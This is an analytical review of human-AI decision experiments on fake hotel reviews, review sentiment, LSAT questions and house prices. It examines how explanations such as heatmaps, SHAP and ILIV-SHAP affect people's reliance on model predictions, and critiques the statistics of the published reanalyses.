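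Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone. The criticism is fair, but Lai and Tan wanted to know how far a model could improve people's decisions while leaving the final choice to them. The design matters more to anyone who pools such experiments and compares each team with its stronger member. By that comparison, almost any explanation would fail in this experiment, because people had so little to add to the model.

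### Heatmaps compared with a statement of accuracy

Guo and colleagues also compared the heatmap group with the group that knew the model's accuracy. The two groups had about the same reliance loss, which is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The group that knew the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss, which is the performance lost by following the AI on the wrong cases.

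The original figures show where this difference comes from. Let $f_R$ be the share of the model's right predictions that people follow, and $f_W$ the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. Since each review has only two possible answers,

$$\text{accuracy}=0.87f_R+0.13(1-f_W),\qquad \text{share followed}=0.87f_R+0.13f_W.$$

The heatmap group was right 72.5% of the time and followed the model 78.7% of the time. Solving the two equations gives $f_R\approx79\%$ and $f_W\approx74\%$. Lai and Tan report that the group that knew the model's accuracy followed the model about as often. If the two rates were equal, that group's accuracy of 74.6% implies that it followed 81% of the right predictions and 66% of the wrong ones.

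This is weak evidence that the statement of accuracy made people more discerning. Each group gave only about 208 answers on reviews that the model got wrong. The difference between 74% and 66% is less than two standard errors, even if we treat each person's answers as independent.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped because it describes how predictions relate to the truth, which a heatmap does not. But participants saw the same statement with every review, so it gave them no information about which predictions were wrong. It might have helped indirectly, if people who knew that the model was usually right disagreed with it only on the reviews they found most suspicious.

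A further experiment by Lai and Tan casts doubt on whether people used the number. They told some participants, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate, which would make its predictions worthless. These participants still did significantly better than those who saw the prediction without a statement about accuracy. The advantage disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". People apparently trusted the model more because the screen mentioned its accuracy, almost regardless of the figure.

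### How much information the explanations contained

The 2026 conference version of *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, reanalyzes the experiment. With accuracy as the payoff, the rational baseline is 50%, because half the reviews are fake. The upper reference point is the score of an ideal decision-maker who reads the review.

The model computes its predictions from the review, so this ceiling must be at least as high as the model's accuracy. The theoretic value is therefore at least about 37 percentage points and at most 50. Guo and colleagues report that the independent value, which is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from the explanation alone, was about 0.4 to 0.5 of the theoretic value. That is a gain of roughly 15 to 25 points, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation would be right 65% to 75% of the time.

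Participants who saw explanations without predictions scored only slightly above 51%, although they could also read the whole review and so had enough information to do better. An ideal decision-maker knows which words are more common in fake reviews, whereas participants had to work this out from three practice reviews. One participant noticed that a fake practice review had many highlights on "my" and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suggest tutorials that teach people what the important words mean, and these results support trying them.

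The independent value is less relevant to people who also see the prediction. An ideal decision-maker gets 87% from the prediction alone, so no explanation could add more than 13 points. The participants who saw both a prediction and an explanation never reached 87%, so their gains could all have come from making better use of the prediction.

### What people gained, and compared with whom

All three explanations had a positive behavioral value, meaning that they raised people's average score.

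| Explanation shown with the prediction | Behavioral value | Interval | Share of predictions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 78.7% |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 | not stated |
| Random highlights | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 73.4% |

Lai and Tan use "control" for people who saw only the review, but Guo and colleagues compare with people who saw the review and the model's prediction, without an explanation. The original accuracies confirm this, since the heatmap group scored 10.6 points above the prediction-only group and the examples group scored 7.8 points above it, close to the reported values. The differences from Lai and Tan's control group would be 21.4 and 18.6 points, and about half of each would be the effect of the prediction.

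### Why random highlights helped

The random highlights marked ten words chosen by chance, so they could not raise the best achievable accuracy or direct people to the useful parts of the text. They still raised people's accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 10 for the real heatmap.

People seem to have gained because they followed the model more often. The two equations above combine into

$$\text{accuracy}=0.13+0.74\times\text{share followed}+0.23\,(f_R-f_W).$$

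Each percentage point increase in how often people follow the AI's predictions adds 0.74 points to accuracy, even if people are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The last term is the benefit of telling them apart.

Lai and Tan do not report exactly how often the prediction-only group followed the model, but the formula gives an upper limit. If this group had followed right and wrong predictions equally often, its accuracy of 61.9% would mean that it followed the model 66% of the time. It followed right predictions somewhat more often, so the true share must be a little lower. The group with random highlights followed 73.4% of predictions, at least 7 points more. That increase alone would raise accuracy by at least 5.4 points, most of the estimated 7-point gain. By the same calculation, the increase in following accounts for at least 9.3 of the 10 points gained with the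 real heatmap.

Lai and Tan found that people followed the model significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones, and took this as evidence that people can get valuable information from the weights. But following a prediction is not the same as judging it well. The extra 5.3 points of following would by itself raise accuracy by about 3.9 points, and the estimated difference between the two behavioral values is only 3. So there is no sign that the real heatmap made people better than the random one at spotting the model's mistakes. They may have learned from the highlights that the model generally looked at sensible words, or the real highlights may simply have been more convincing. (The intervals for the two behavioral values also overlap widely, so the difference itself is uncertain.)

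Persuasion helped here because the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own were right about half the time. In a task where the model was usually wrong when people disagreed with it, the same highlights would lower people's scores. Explanations can raise the behavioral value by persuading or by informing, which is a good reason to include a group with random explanations. Without that group, a researcher could have credited the whole 10-point gain to the words the heatmap highlighted.

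### Why the two reanalyses sound different

The group that saw a prediction and a heatmap scored 72.5%. The 2024 reanalysis uses the model's own accuracy of 87% as its lower reference point, which puts the group 14.5 points below it. The 2026 reanalysis uses a baseline of 50%, which puts the group 22.5 points above it. That gain is between 45% of the theoretic value, if the ceiling is 100%, and 61%, if the ceiling is 87%.

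| | 2024 reanalysis | 2026 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reference point | always following the model, 87% | knowing only that half the reviews are fake, 50% |
| Upper reference point | best choice between the person's answer and the model's | best answer from reading the review |
| Question | Did people and the model do better together than the model alone? | Did the explanation improve people's decisions? |

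Explanations made people more accurate, but not more accurate than the model. The 2024 comparison is relevant to deciding whether to keep a person in the process, while the 2026 one is relevant if a person will make the final choice anyway, perhaps for legal reasons.

The reanalyses also treat the explanations differently. In 2024, Guo and colleagues left the explanations out when they calculated the ceiling, because explanations cannot raise it. In 2026, they needed the explanations to calculate each one's independent value, but the published data did not include them, so they generated new ones by following Lai and Tan's description.

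The new explanations may differ from the ones participants saw. For the examples, Guo and colleagues picked the nearest review with the same predicted label and the nearest with a different one, while Lai and Tan picked the nearest genuine review and the nearest fake one. For the heatmaps, the main text of the 2026 paper describes LIME but the appendix describes the model's own weights, and the two methods could highlight different words. The new random highlights are almost certainly on different words from the old ones.

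This affects the independent values but not the behavioral values, which come from the answers of people who saw the original explanations. The behavioral values are also more reliable because they need only a comparison between randomly assigned groups, whereas the 2024 reanalysis depends on an estimate of what each person would have answered without the model. The group that judged the reviews without help gave only five answers per review.

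The 2026 baseline also depends on the dataset's even split between genuine and fake reviews. If only 10% of the reviews on a real website were fake, and the model was still right 87% of the time on each kind, it would flag 87 fake reviews and 117 genuine ones in every 1,000. A flagged review would therefore still be more likely genuine than fake. An ideal decision-maker who wanted to maximize accuracy and saw only the prediction would ignore it, call every review genuine, and be right 90% of the time. The prediction would add nothing to this decision-maker's accuracy, whereas it adds 37 points with the experiment's even split.

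## Reanalysis of studies on review sentiment and law-school test questions

In the hotel-review experiment, the model was so much more accurate than people that they could improve their scores by following it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same imbalance in eight earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's. Explanations raised people's scores in these studies, but the AI would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

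### Three tasks with a well-matched AI

Participants judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

| Task | Items per participant | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| LSAT questions, four options | 20 | 65% | 67% |

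The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained further for each task. They left out ambiguous reviews and chose the rest so that the AI got 42 of 50 right. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers and put about 100 in each group.

One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. A "top-1" explanation supported only the AI's answer, while a "top-2" explanation also supported its second choice. An "adaptive" explanation switched from top-1 to top-2 when the AI's confidence was low.

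For the reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight. Another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT questions, the researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length.

Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, so they could discover how reliable the AI was. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Always following the AI would not earn a bonus.

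The confidence scores were useful to participants even without explanations. The AI got 24 of its 25 most confident beer-review predictions right, and 18 of the other 25. The same was true of the books. Someone who saw only the prediction and the half it fell in should still have followed the AI every time, because it was right 72% of the time even in the less confident half. But someone who also read the reviews could have used the scores to decide which predictions to check more carefully, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in that half. The explanations therefore had to improve on predictions with confidence scores, whereas the hotel-review explanations had to improve only on predictions alone.

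### More agreement with the AI, right or wrong

On all three tasks, every group that saw the AI's advice did better on average than people alone or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. With the same advice, accuracy was 2.2% higher on book reviews and 20.1% higher on LSAT questions, relative to the accuracy of people alone.

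Bansal and colleagues detected no benefit from adding explanations to the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, participants were 88% accurate with top-1 explanations and 89% accurate with confidence alone (p = 0.24), and the differences on the other tasks were not significant either. On the review tasks, participants did no better with phrases picked by a person than with phrases picked by LIME, although more of them rated the person's phrases as helpful.

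The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-1 explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those reviews offsets a loss of more than five points on the other eight. People can therefore accept wrong advice considerably more often while their average accuracy barely changes.

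Books were an exception. Top-1 explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, which adds less than one point to overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books and learned to rely on it less. When the researchers classified participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI, 30% of those who judged books said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT.

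About 17% of participants reported using explanations to check the AI on the reviews, compared with 2% on the LSAT, where checking an argument takes more work. More people said the highlights helped them read faster.

### Small reliance loss on the LSAT

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the framework from *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* to the LSAT answers. All groups scored higher than both humans alone and the AI alone, but their gain over the better of the two was only a small part of what an ideal decision-maker would have gained by choosing between the human's and the AI's answers.

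Bansal and colleagues emphasised that explanations led people to accept wrong advice. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Neither discrimination loss nor the loss from following the AI too often was significantly lower in the groups that saw explanations.

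A hypothetical participant shows how this can happen. The AI gets 13 of the 20 questions right, as in the experiment, and the participant would get 12 right alone.

| Who is right | Questions | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | Gives the shared answer |
| Only the AI | 5 | Follows the AI on 4 |
| Only the person | 4 | Follows the AI on 2 |
| Neither, with different answers | 2 | Follows the AI on 1 |
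| Neither, with the same answer | 1 | Gives the shared answer |

The participant gets 14 answers right, one more than the AI alone. The ideal decision-maker gets 17 right, so the participant achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over the AI.

The participant's reliance loss is zero, although accepting three wrong recommendations and rejecting one right one looks like over-reliance. The participant follows the AI on seven of the eleven disagreements. The ideal decision-maker could also follow it on seven without loss, by choosing the five questions where only the AI is right and the two where both answers are wrong. The whole gap of three questions is therefore discrimination loss.

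This participant needs to know which of the AI's answers to reject, and being more sceptical in general would not help. If they rejected the AI's answer on one of the seven questions, chosen at random, they would lose a right answer with probability 4/7 and gain one with probability 2/7.

The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. An explanation that makes people accept both right and wrong advice does not help them distinguish right advice from wrong. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that explanations should inform people rather than convince them. The reanalysis also gives a reason to doubt remedies that only lower people's trust in the AI.

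### How much of the gap comes from the ceiling

The main LSAT analysis uses the overfitted ceiling, which assumes perfect hindsight. This ceiling is correct under the definition because an LSAT question has one correct answer that follows from its text, so an ideal decision-maker who sees the question knows the answer. The same ceiling is too high for hotel reviews, because the text leaves doubt about whether a review is fake.

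This ceiling represents someone who can solve every question and therefore needs neither the AI nor its explanation. Participants add to the discrimination loss when a question is too hard for them to tell which answer is right, so a large loss may mainly reflect hard questions. It is not evidence that people overlooked useful information in the explanations, because the calculation left the explanations out.

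A more practical ceiling would be the score of someone who cannot solve the questions but makes the best use of the AI's confidence and their own doubts. If that score were 15 in the example above, the participant with 14 right answers would have gained half of the available improvement instead of a quarter, and would be one question short of the ceiling instead of three.

Hindsight also affects how the loss divides. In the example, following the AI on five to seven disagreements adds no loss for relying on it too much or too little, because an ideal decision-maker with hindsight always puts the extra acceptances where they do no harm. If nobody could tell the disagreements apart, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, since it is right on five of the eleven and the person on four. A participant who followed it seven times would then be relying on it too little. Real participants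 scored higher than either the AI or the person alone, so they must have had some ability to tell the cases apart, but their scores don't show how much better they could have become.

Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis in an appendix with the grouped signals that give their lower bound. They again found considerable room for improvement, modest reliance loss and larger discrimination loss. This supports their conclusion that discrimination loss is the larger of the two, but less strongly than it appears to.

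The LSAT experiment had only 20 questions, and about 100 people in each group answered each one. According to their description, Guo and colleagues randomly split the data, in which each row is one person's answer, into training and test sets, so the same questions would appear in both. A method that memorized the answers to all 20 questions would score equally well on both sets, so comparing the scores would not reveal the overfitting. Holding out whole questions would solve this, but 20 questions are too few to do it well.

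As with the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues had to estimate what each participant would have answered alone, here from the distribution of unassisted answers to the same question. Some of the apparent disagreements between participants and the AI may therefore not have been real. The finding that people followed the AI on the wrong questions is plausible, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

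### What the explanations added on reviews

In the 2026 paper, Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the beer and book reviews and included the explanations in the calculation. They first estimated the behavioral value of each explanation relative to the group that saw the AI's answer and confidence.

| Explanation | Beer reviews (interval) | Book reviews (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
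| Top-2 | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Adaptive | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Adaptive, phrases picked by a person | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

These effects are small, with narrow intervals. The largest is a two-point loss from top-2 explanations on beer reviews, compared with gains of 7 to 10 points on hotel reviews.

They then asked how much an ideal decision-maker who already had people's answers $H$ would gain from the explanation $Z$:

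$$R_{H\cup Z}-R_H.$$

This was almost zero for every explanation except top-1 on books. The explanations did contain information about the sentiment of the reviews. For example, top-1 explanations on books were worth about half as much on their own as the full text. But people's answers already contained most of this information.

When people are accurate, an explanation must provide strong evidence to have any measured value. If a person is right 89% of the time, as participants judging beer reviews were on average when they saw the AI's confidence, the odds that any one answer is right are about eight to one. An ideal decision-maker would overrule that person only after seeing something in the explanation that is more than about eight times as common when the person is wrong as when they are right. A weaker clue would lower its confidence in the person's answer without changing its decision,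 so it would have no measured value. If participants had stated probabilities instead of answering "positive" or "negative", weaker clues could have shown some value for those who were unsure.

The estimates also come from only 50 reviews per dataset, with eight AI mistakes in each. Even with ten explanation groups, the fewest Guo and colleagues tried, each group would hold about five reviews. Overfitting pushes the estimated value up, so it could explain the exception on books but not the values near zero. Grouping could still have produced those low values by merging explanations that meant different things. Top-1 explanations on books, the exception, raised people's accuracy by only one point, the same as adaptive explanations, which added almost no information to people's answers.

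### Would the framework have predicted the result?

Guo and colleagues claim that researchers who applied their framework before the review experiments would have predicted that the explanations would not be effective. The calculation needs only the explanations and the answers of people who had not seen them. Researchers can collect both in a pilot, so they could have made such a prediction. But Guo and colleagues already knew the outcome when they wrote this, and they had not said in advance how low the value had to be to predict no effect.

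An explanation with low information value can still have an effect. Random highlights on hotel reviews helped people because the model was much more accurate than they were. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and people who saw its answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, so following it more often in general would have done little for them. A null result was therefore likely because of the AI's accuracy relative to people's, which the information value of the explanations does not measure.

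The prediction also assumes that the highlights would not help people read the reviews. The ideal decision-maker in the calculation has people's answers and the explanation, but not the text. Participants had the text and still misjudged beer reviews about 11% of the time, although the researchers had selected unambiguous ones. Highlighting a sentence they had misread could have helped, even if the highlight contained little information by itself. For the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues attribute most of the explanations' potential to helping people use the text. To predict a null result for sentiment, they would have to argue that the highlights would not help in this way, perhaps because the reviews were easy to read.

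Bansal and colleagues had predicted part of the null result before their main study. In a pilot on beer reviews, with 50 people in each of three groups, they found no significant gain from explanations. They then hypothesized that top-1 explanations would do about as well as confidence alone. They wrongly expected that adaptive explanations would improve on this, and that adaptive explanations with better content would do better still.

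The framework would have been most useful for these two predictions. Estimates near zero for the adaptive explanations, including those with phrases picked by a person, would have given researchers a reason to redesign the explanations before recruiting hundreds of people. It is still unclear whether researchers should trust such estimates, because a reanalysis of two studies with known results is a weak test. In a better test, researchers would publish estimates, some high and some low, for several planned explanations before anyone saw the participants' scores.

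### The same null result on two tasks

The reanalyses suggest different reasons for the lack of improvement. On the reviews, the explanations added little information beyond what people's answers already reflected, so teaching people to read the highlights more carefully would probably have helped little. On the LSAT questions, people often chose the wrong answer when either their own or the AI's was right.

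This contrast depends partly on the measures. The LSAT analysis measures how much people could gain by choosing better between two answers, while the review analysis measures what the explanations add to people's answers. The LSAT measure would show room for improvement on beer reviews too. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the person, the AI or both would be right on about 97% of reviews, 13 points above the AI alone. Participants who saw the AI's confidence gained 5 of those points.

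Guo and colleagues did not report the second measure for the LSAT, so we don't know whether its explanations contained information that people failed to use, but the way they were written gives some reason to doubt it. The explanations for the correct answers came from a test-preparation book, and a researcher wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. Someone who could not solve the question would have had little in the style of an argument to show whether it was sound, and judging its content would have required much of the reasoning that the question tested.

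## A house-price experiment designed around the benchmark

A stricter test is to predict, before an experiment, which AI model or explanation will help people most. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman tried this in a preregistered experiment on house prices, reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. (The ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference lists the paper as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*.) They built two AI models that were about equally accurate but differed in how much they could add to people's guesses. They predicted that people would gain more from the model with more to add, especially with a new kind of explanation that highlights what people's guesses lack.

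### Two models with the same accuracy

The researchers recruited 421 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and report giving each of them 12 houses from a set of 733 in Ames, Iowa. Participants first guessed the price of all 12 from six features. They then saw an AI prediction for each house and revised their guess. Four features were easy to understand: year of construction, living area, garage size and number of fireplaces. The other two were the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers renamed these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled them, so that people could see the numbers but not tell what they meant.

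One model used all six features, and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs to lower its accuracy to match the four-feature model's.

| Model | Average error | Value added to people's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Six features | 14.30% | 4.61 points |
| Four features | 14.51% | 2.00 points |

The last column is the human-complementary value of each model's predictions, in points of average percentage error. The six-feature model has the higher value because it uses information that people could not interpret. But someone who copied the predictions would do only 0.21 points better with that model, so a person has to combine its prediction with their own guess to benefit from the difference in value.

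Participants had little financial reason to do this well. They earned three dollars plus a bonus of up to three dollars, which shrank as the average squared error of their 24 guesses grew. Under this scheme, an ideal decision-maker who had people's guesses would earn about 11 cents more with help from the six-feature model and 6 cents more with help from the four-feature model.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

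SHAP scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features of a case, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. Let $g(S)$ be the prediction one would expect from knowing only the features in the set $S$. With $m$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

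$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[g(S\cup\{i\})-g(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

Suppose a model uses only living area and Feature Y, and its average prediction is \$180,000. For one house, the expected prediction is \$210,000 from living area alone, \$190,000 from Feature Y alone and \$240,000 from both. Living area adds \$30,000 if it is considered first and \$50,000 if it is considered second, so its score is the average, \$40,000. Feature Y adds \$10,000 or \$30,000, so its score is \$20,000. The scores sum to \$60,000, the difference between this prediction and the average one.

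A SHAP score describes a feature's effect on the prediction, whether or not the person has already taken that feature into account. In 2024, Guo and colleagues suggested that explanations could instead highlight signals that would add a lot to people's decisions but little to the AI's predictions.

### How the new explanation divides a payoff

The new explanation, ILIV-SHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the prediction with a payoff. (ILIV stands for instance-level information value, meaning the value of one particular prediction.) The researchers calculate the payoff for a set of features as follows:

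1. Take the cases for which the model makes the prediction in question.
2. Give an ideal decision-maker the person's guess and the partial prediction $g(S)$, as if $g(S)$ were the model's actual prediction.
3. Score the resulting decisions against the true outcomes of those cases.
4. Subtract the score of an ideal decision-maker who has only the person's guess.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that Shapley scores depend heavily on which quantity is divided. Here, the amount subtracted in step 4 cancels, because the formula uses only differences between payoffs and that amount is the same for every set of features. People's guesses can therefore affect the scores only by changing how the ideal decision-maker acts on a partial prediction.

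In the example, suppose people's guesses reflect living area but not Feature Y, so an ideal decision-maker with only the guess would estimate \$210,000. Suppose also that it takes any prediction at face value, and that houses predicted to sell for \$240,000 sell for that much on average. The table gives the squared error caused by the wrong estimate, in millions of squared dollars.

| Features known | Estimate | Squared error | Payoff compared with the guess alone |
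|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$180,000 | 3,600 | −2,700 |
| Living area | \$210,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Feature Y | \$190,000 | 2,500 | −1,600 |
| Both | \$240,000 | 0 | 900 |

Living area gets a score of 2,600 (the average of 2,700 and 2,500), and Feature Y gets 1,000. The prediction improves on the guess by only 900, all of it from Feature Y, because people already knew the living area. The researchers write that the scores add up to the information value of the prediction, which is true only if the average prediction is worth exactly as much as the guess alone. In this example, it is worth 2,700 less.

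The example is an extreme case, because its ideal decision-maker ignores the guess once it has a prediction. In the experiment, the new scores did not always match SHAP's order. One published screenshot lists Feature Y first, although it lowered the prediction by \$6,200, less than the \$13,300 for the number of fireplaces. But the scores may still have given credit to features that people had already used.

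Participants in the SHAP groups saw a table of the features with their SHAP scores in dollars. Those who got the new explanation saw the same table sorted by ILIV-SHAP score. It highlighted the features whose ILIV-SHAP scores were worth at least 25 cents of bonus, and participants read that the model got a significant amount of "human-complementary information" from these features. The researchers had calculated the ILIV-SHAP scores from the guesses of other people recruited before the main study.

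### Results for the two predictions

The table shows how many percentage points each group's average error fell between the first and second guesses, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
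| All three groups | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

As predicted, the new explanation reduced error with the six-feature model by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). SHAP alone made no detectable difference, much as with the explanations in the earlier experiments.

The results give little support to the prediction about the models. Across all the explanations, people gained 0.28 points more from the six-feature model, but the intervals overlap and the difference is not significant (p = 0.555). The difference is also close to that model's 0.21-point advantage in accuracy, so people may just have moved towards a slightly better prediction. Among people who did not see the new explanation, those with the four-feature model gained slightly more, contrary to the prediction. The model with the higher human-complementary value was therefore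 more helpful only when participants also saw the new explanation.

With the four-feature model, people who saw the new explanation gained about a point less than those who saw none. Averaged over the two models, the gain was about 6.1 points with or without the explanation. The case for ILIV-SHAP therefore depends on using it with a model that has a lot to add, and a designer would need to know in advance whether the model does.

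The intervals are probably too narrow. The group with the six-feature model and the new explanation had 70 people who made 12 revisions each, and its interval is as wide as one would expect from 840 independent revisions. If the correlation between one person's gains on different houses were 0.2, the intervals would be almost 1.8 times as wide. Neither advantage of the new explanation would then be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the number of tests.

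The researchers' printed regression has a more basic problem. It includes the group and the round, but no term that lets the effect of the round differ between groups. The model therefore makes errors shrink by roughly the same proportion in every group, so a group that was less accurate in both rounds appears to gain more. For example, if errors shrink by a fifth, a group that starts at 35% error appears to gain 7 points and one that starts at 30% appears to gain 6. If the researchers fitted the regression as printed, the differences in the table are poor evidence about the explanations. The printed formula may just omit a term, which others can check using the researchers' released data and code.

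### Why people gained more than the estimated value

All six groups gained more than the 4.61 or 2.00 points that their model could supposedly add. Most of this discrepancy probably comes from different starting points. The human-complementary value of the prediction is $R_{H\cup\hat Y}-R_H$, and $R_H$ is a calibrated score, so it already corrects consistent errors in people's guesses. Participants' gains start from their raw score $B$, before any such correction. The most they could gain by using their guess and the prediction is therefore

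$$R_{H\cup\hat Y}-B=\underbrace{(R_{H\cup\hat Y}-R_H)}_{\text{human-complementary value}}+\underbrace{(R_H-B)}_{\text{use loss of the first guesses}}.$$

Suppose a participant guesses every price \$30,000 too low. An ideal decision-maker can correct this without the AI, so the correction does not count towards the AI's value. But the participant may notice the mistake only when they see the AI's predictions, and the improvement then counts as part of the gain.

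The published numbers give a rough estimate of this use loss. People who saw the four-feature model without an explanation gained 6.33 points, and the model's information could account for 2.00 of those. If the estimates are right, the use loss was therefore at least 4.33 points. It should be about the same in every group, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Someone with the six-feature model could then have gained at least 8.9 points, but the most successful group gained 6.94.

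*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly divides the effect of AI help into the information it adds to what the person knows and the distortion in how the person uses that information. The experiment suggests that the value of the information can predict the total effect poorly when people's first guesses are badly calibrated, because any reasonable prediction will help them correct the scale of their guesses.

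No group revised its guesses without an AI prediction, so the gain includes any benefit from looking at the same house a second time. This affects all six groups and doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes the gains a less reliable measure of the AI's help.

The researchers also based participants' bonuses on squared error but reported their main results in percentage error, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a house is equally likely to sell for \$100,000 or \$200,000, a guess of \$150,000 minimizes expected squared error, but a guess of \$100,000 minimizes expected percentage error, because the same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price. Participants who followed their incentives would therefore have some use loss even if their beliefs were perfect.

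### What the highlights may have done

The researchers acknowledge that they built complementarity into the experiment as a proof of concept. They hid the meaning of two useful features from people, gave those features to one model, and added noise so that this model would not be more accurate. This is a reasonable way to test whether the calculation can work, but a real designer would have to find out what people cannot interpret. It may be common for people to see information they cannot interpret, as when a patient sees a laboratory result without knowing the normal range.

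Participants never saw ILIV-SHAP without SHAP, so its separate effect is unknown. The comparison with SHAP alone tests three changes together: a new order, highlighting and a sentence explaining the highlighting. Any of these might have affected people whether or not the scores were right. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlights produced most of the gain that real ones did, but the house-price experiment had no group that saw random highlights. Highlighting the features with the largest SHAP scores would have been another useful comparison.

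The answers give some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that highlights just persuade people to follow the model. With the six-feature model, final guesses were further from its prediction on average with the new explanation (30% of the sale price) than with SHAP alone (21%) or no explanation (23%). A few extreme answers probably explain the higher average, since three-quarters of the guesses in that group were less than 30% away. If highlighting helped in general, the gain should also have risen with the four-feature model, but it fell.

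It is still unclear whether the highlights helped people judge when to move towards the prediction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations led people to follow right advice more often but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. A similar analysis of the house prices would compare how far people moved towards predictions that were closer to the true price than their first guess with how far they moved towards predictions that were further away.

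### Reuse of the data and related work

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reused the released data to train a program that decides when to ask a person for a revised guess. Gao and colleagues found 437 participants and only 240 distinct houses in the data. The original analysis left out 16 people who never revised their guesses, repeated the same answer many times or greatly overestimated prices in both rounds. Gao and colleagues kept them because the exclusion rules depend partly on answers people gave after seeing the AI.

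Gao and colleagues compared the person's first guess, each model's prediction, and a revised guess under each of the six conditions. If the program had to use the same option for every house, the best was the four-feature model's prediction, with an average error of 13.35%. It beat the revised guesses even when there was no penalty for asking for a revision. They scored the revised guesses using a simulation fitted to participants' answers, so this result is not a direct measurement. But it suggests that people with the new explanation still did worse than a model alone, although they improved on their first guesses.

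A program that could choose a different option for each house reduced the error to 10.6% on participants it had not seen. It requested a revision on only 29 of 1,044 occasions, and nearly all its gain came from choosing among the first guess and the two models' predictions. The gain disappeared in one of two repeat analyses that used other random splits of the participants. The same houses could appear in both the training and test data, so the program may have learned which model was closer for particular houses.

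*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* includes a second test of whether human-complementary value predicts which AI will help. The test uses data Vodrahalli and colleagues collected from 1,088 people, who stated their confidence on four yes-or-no tasks before and after receiving AI advice.

| Task | Estimated value of the AI's advice | Actual reduction in squared error |
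|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The researchers conclude that the estimated value predicts the improvement. It does for the top two tasks, but people gained more than twice as much on Cities as on Census, even though Cities had the lower estimated value. Four tasks are too few to say much about the relationship.

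The estimate for Art also looks too high. People's squared error on that task was 0.243 before advice. If the estimate were correct, an ideal decision-maker with the advice would have an error of at most 0.066 and be right at least 87% of the time. But Gao and colleagues found that the AI was right about 78% of the time on Art, and that combining its answers with simulated people's answers barely improved on that. The estimate may be overfitted, for instance if the AI's exact confidence identified individual questions.

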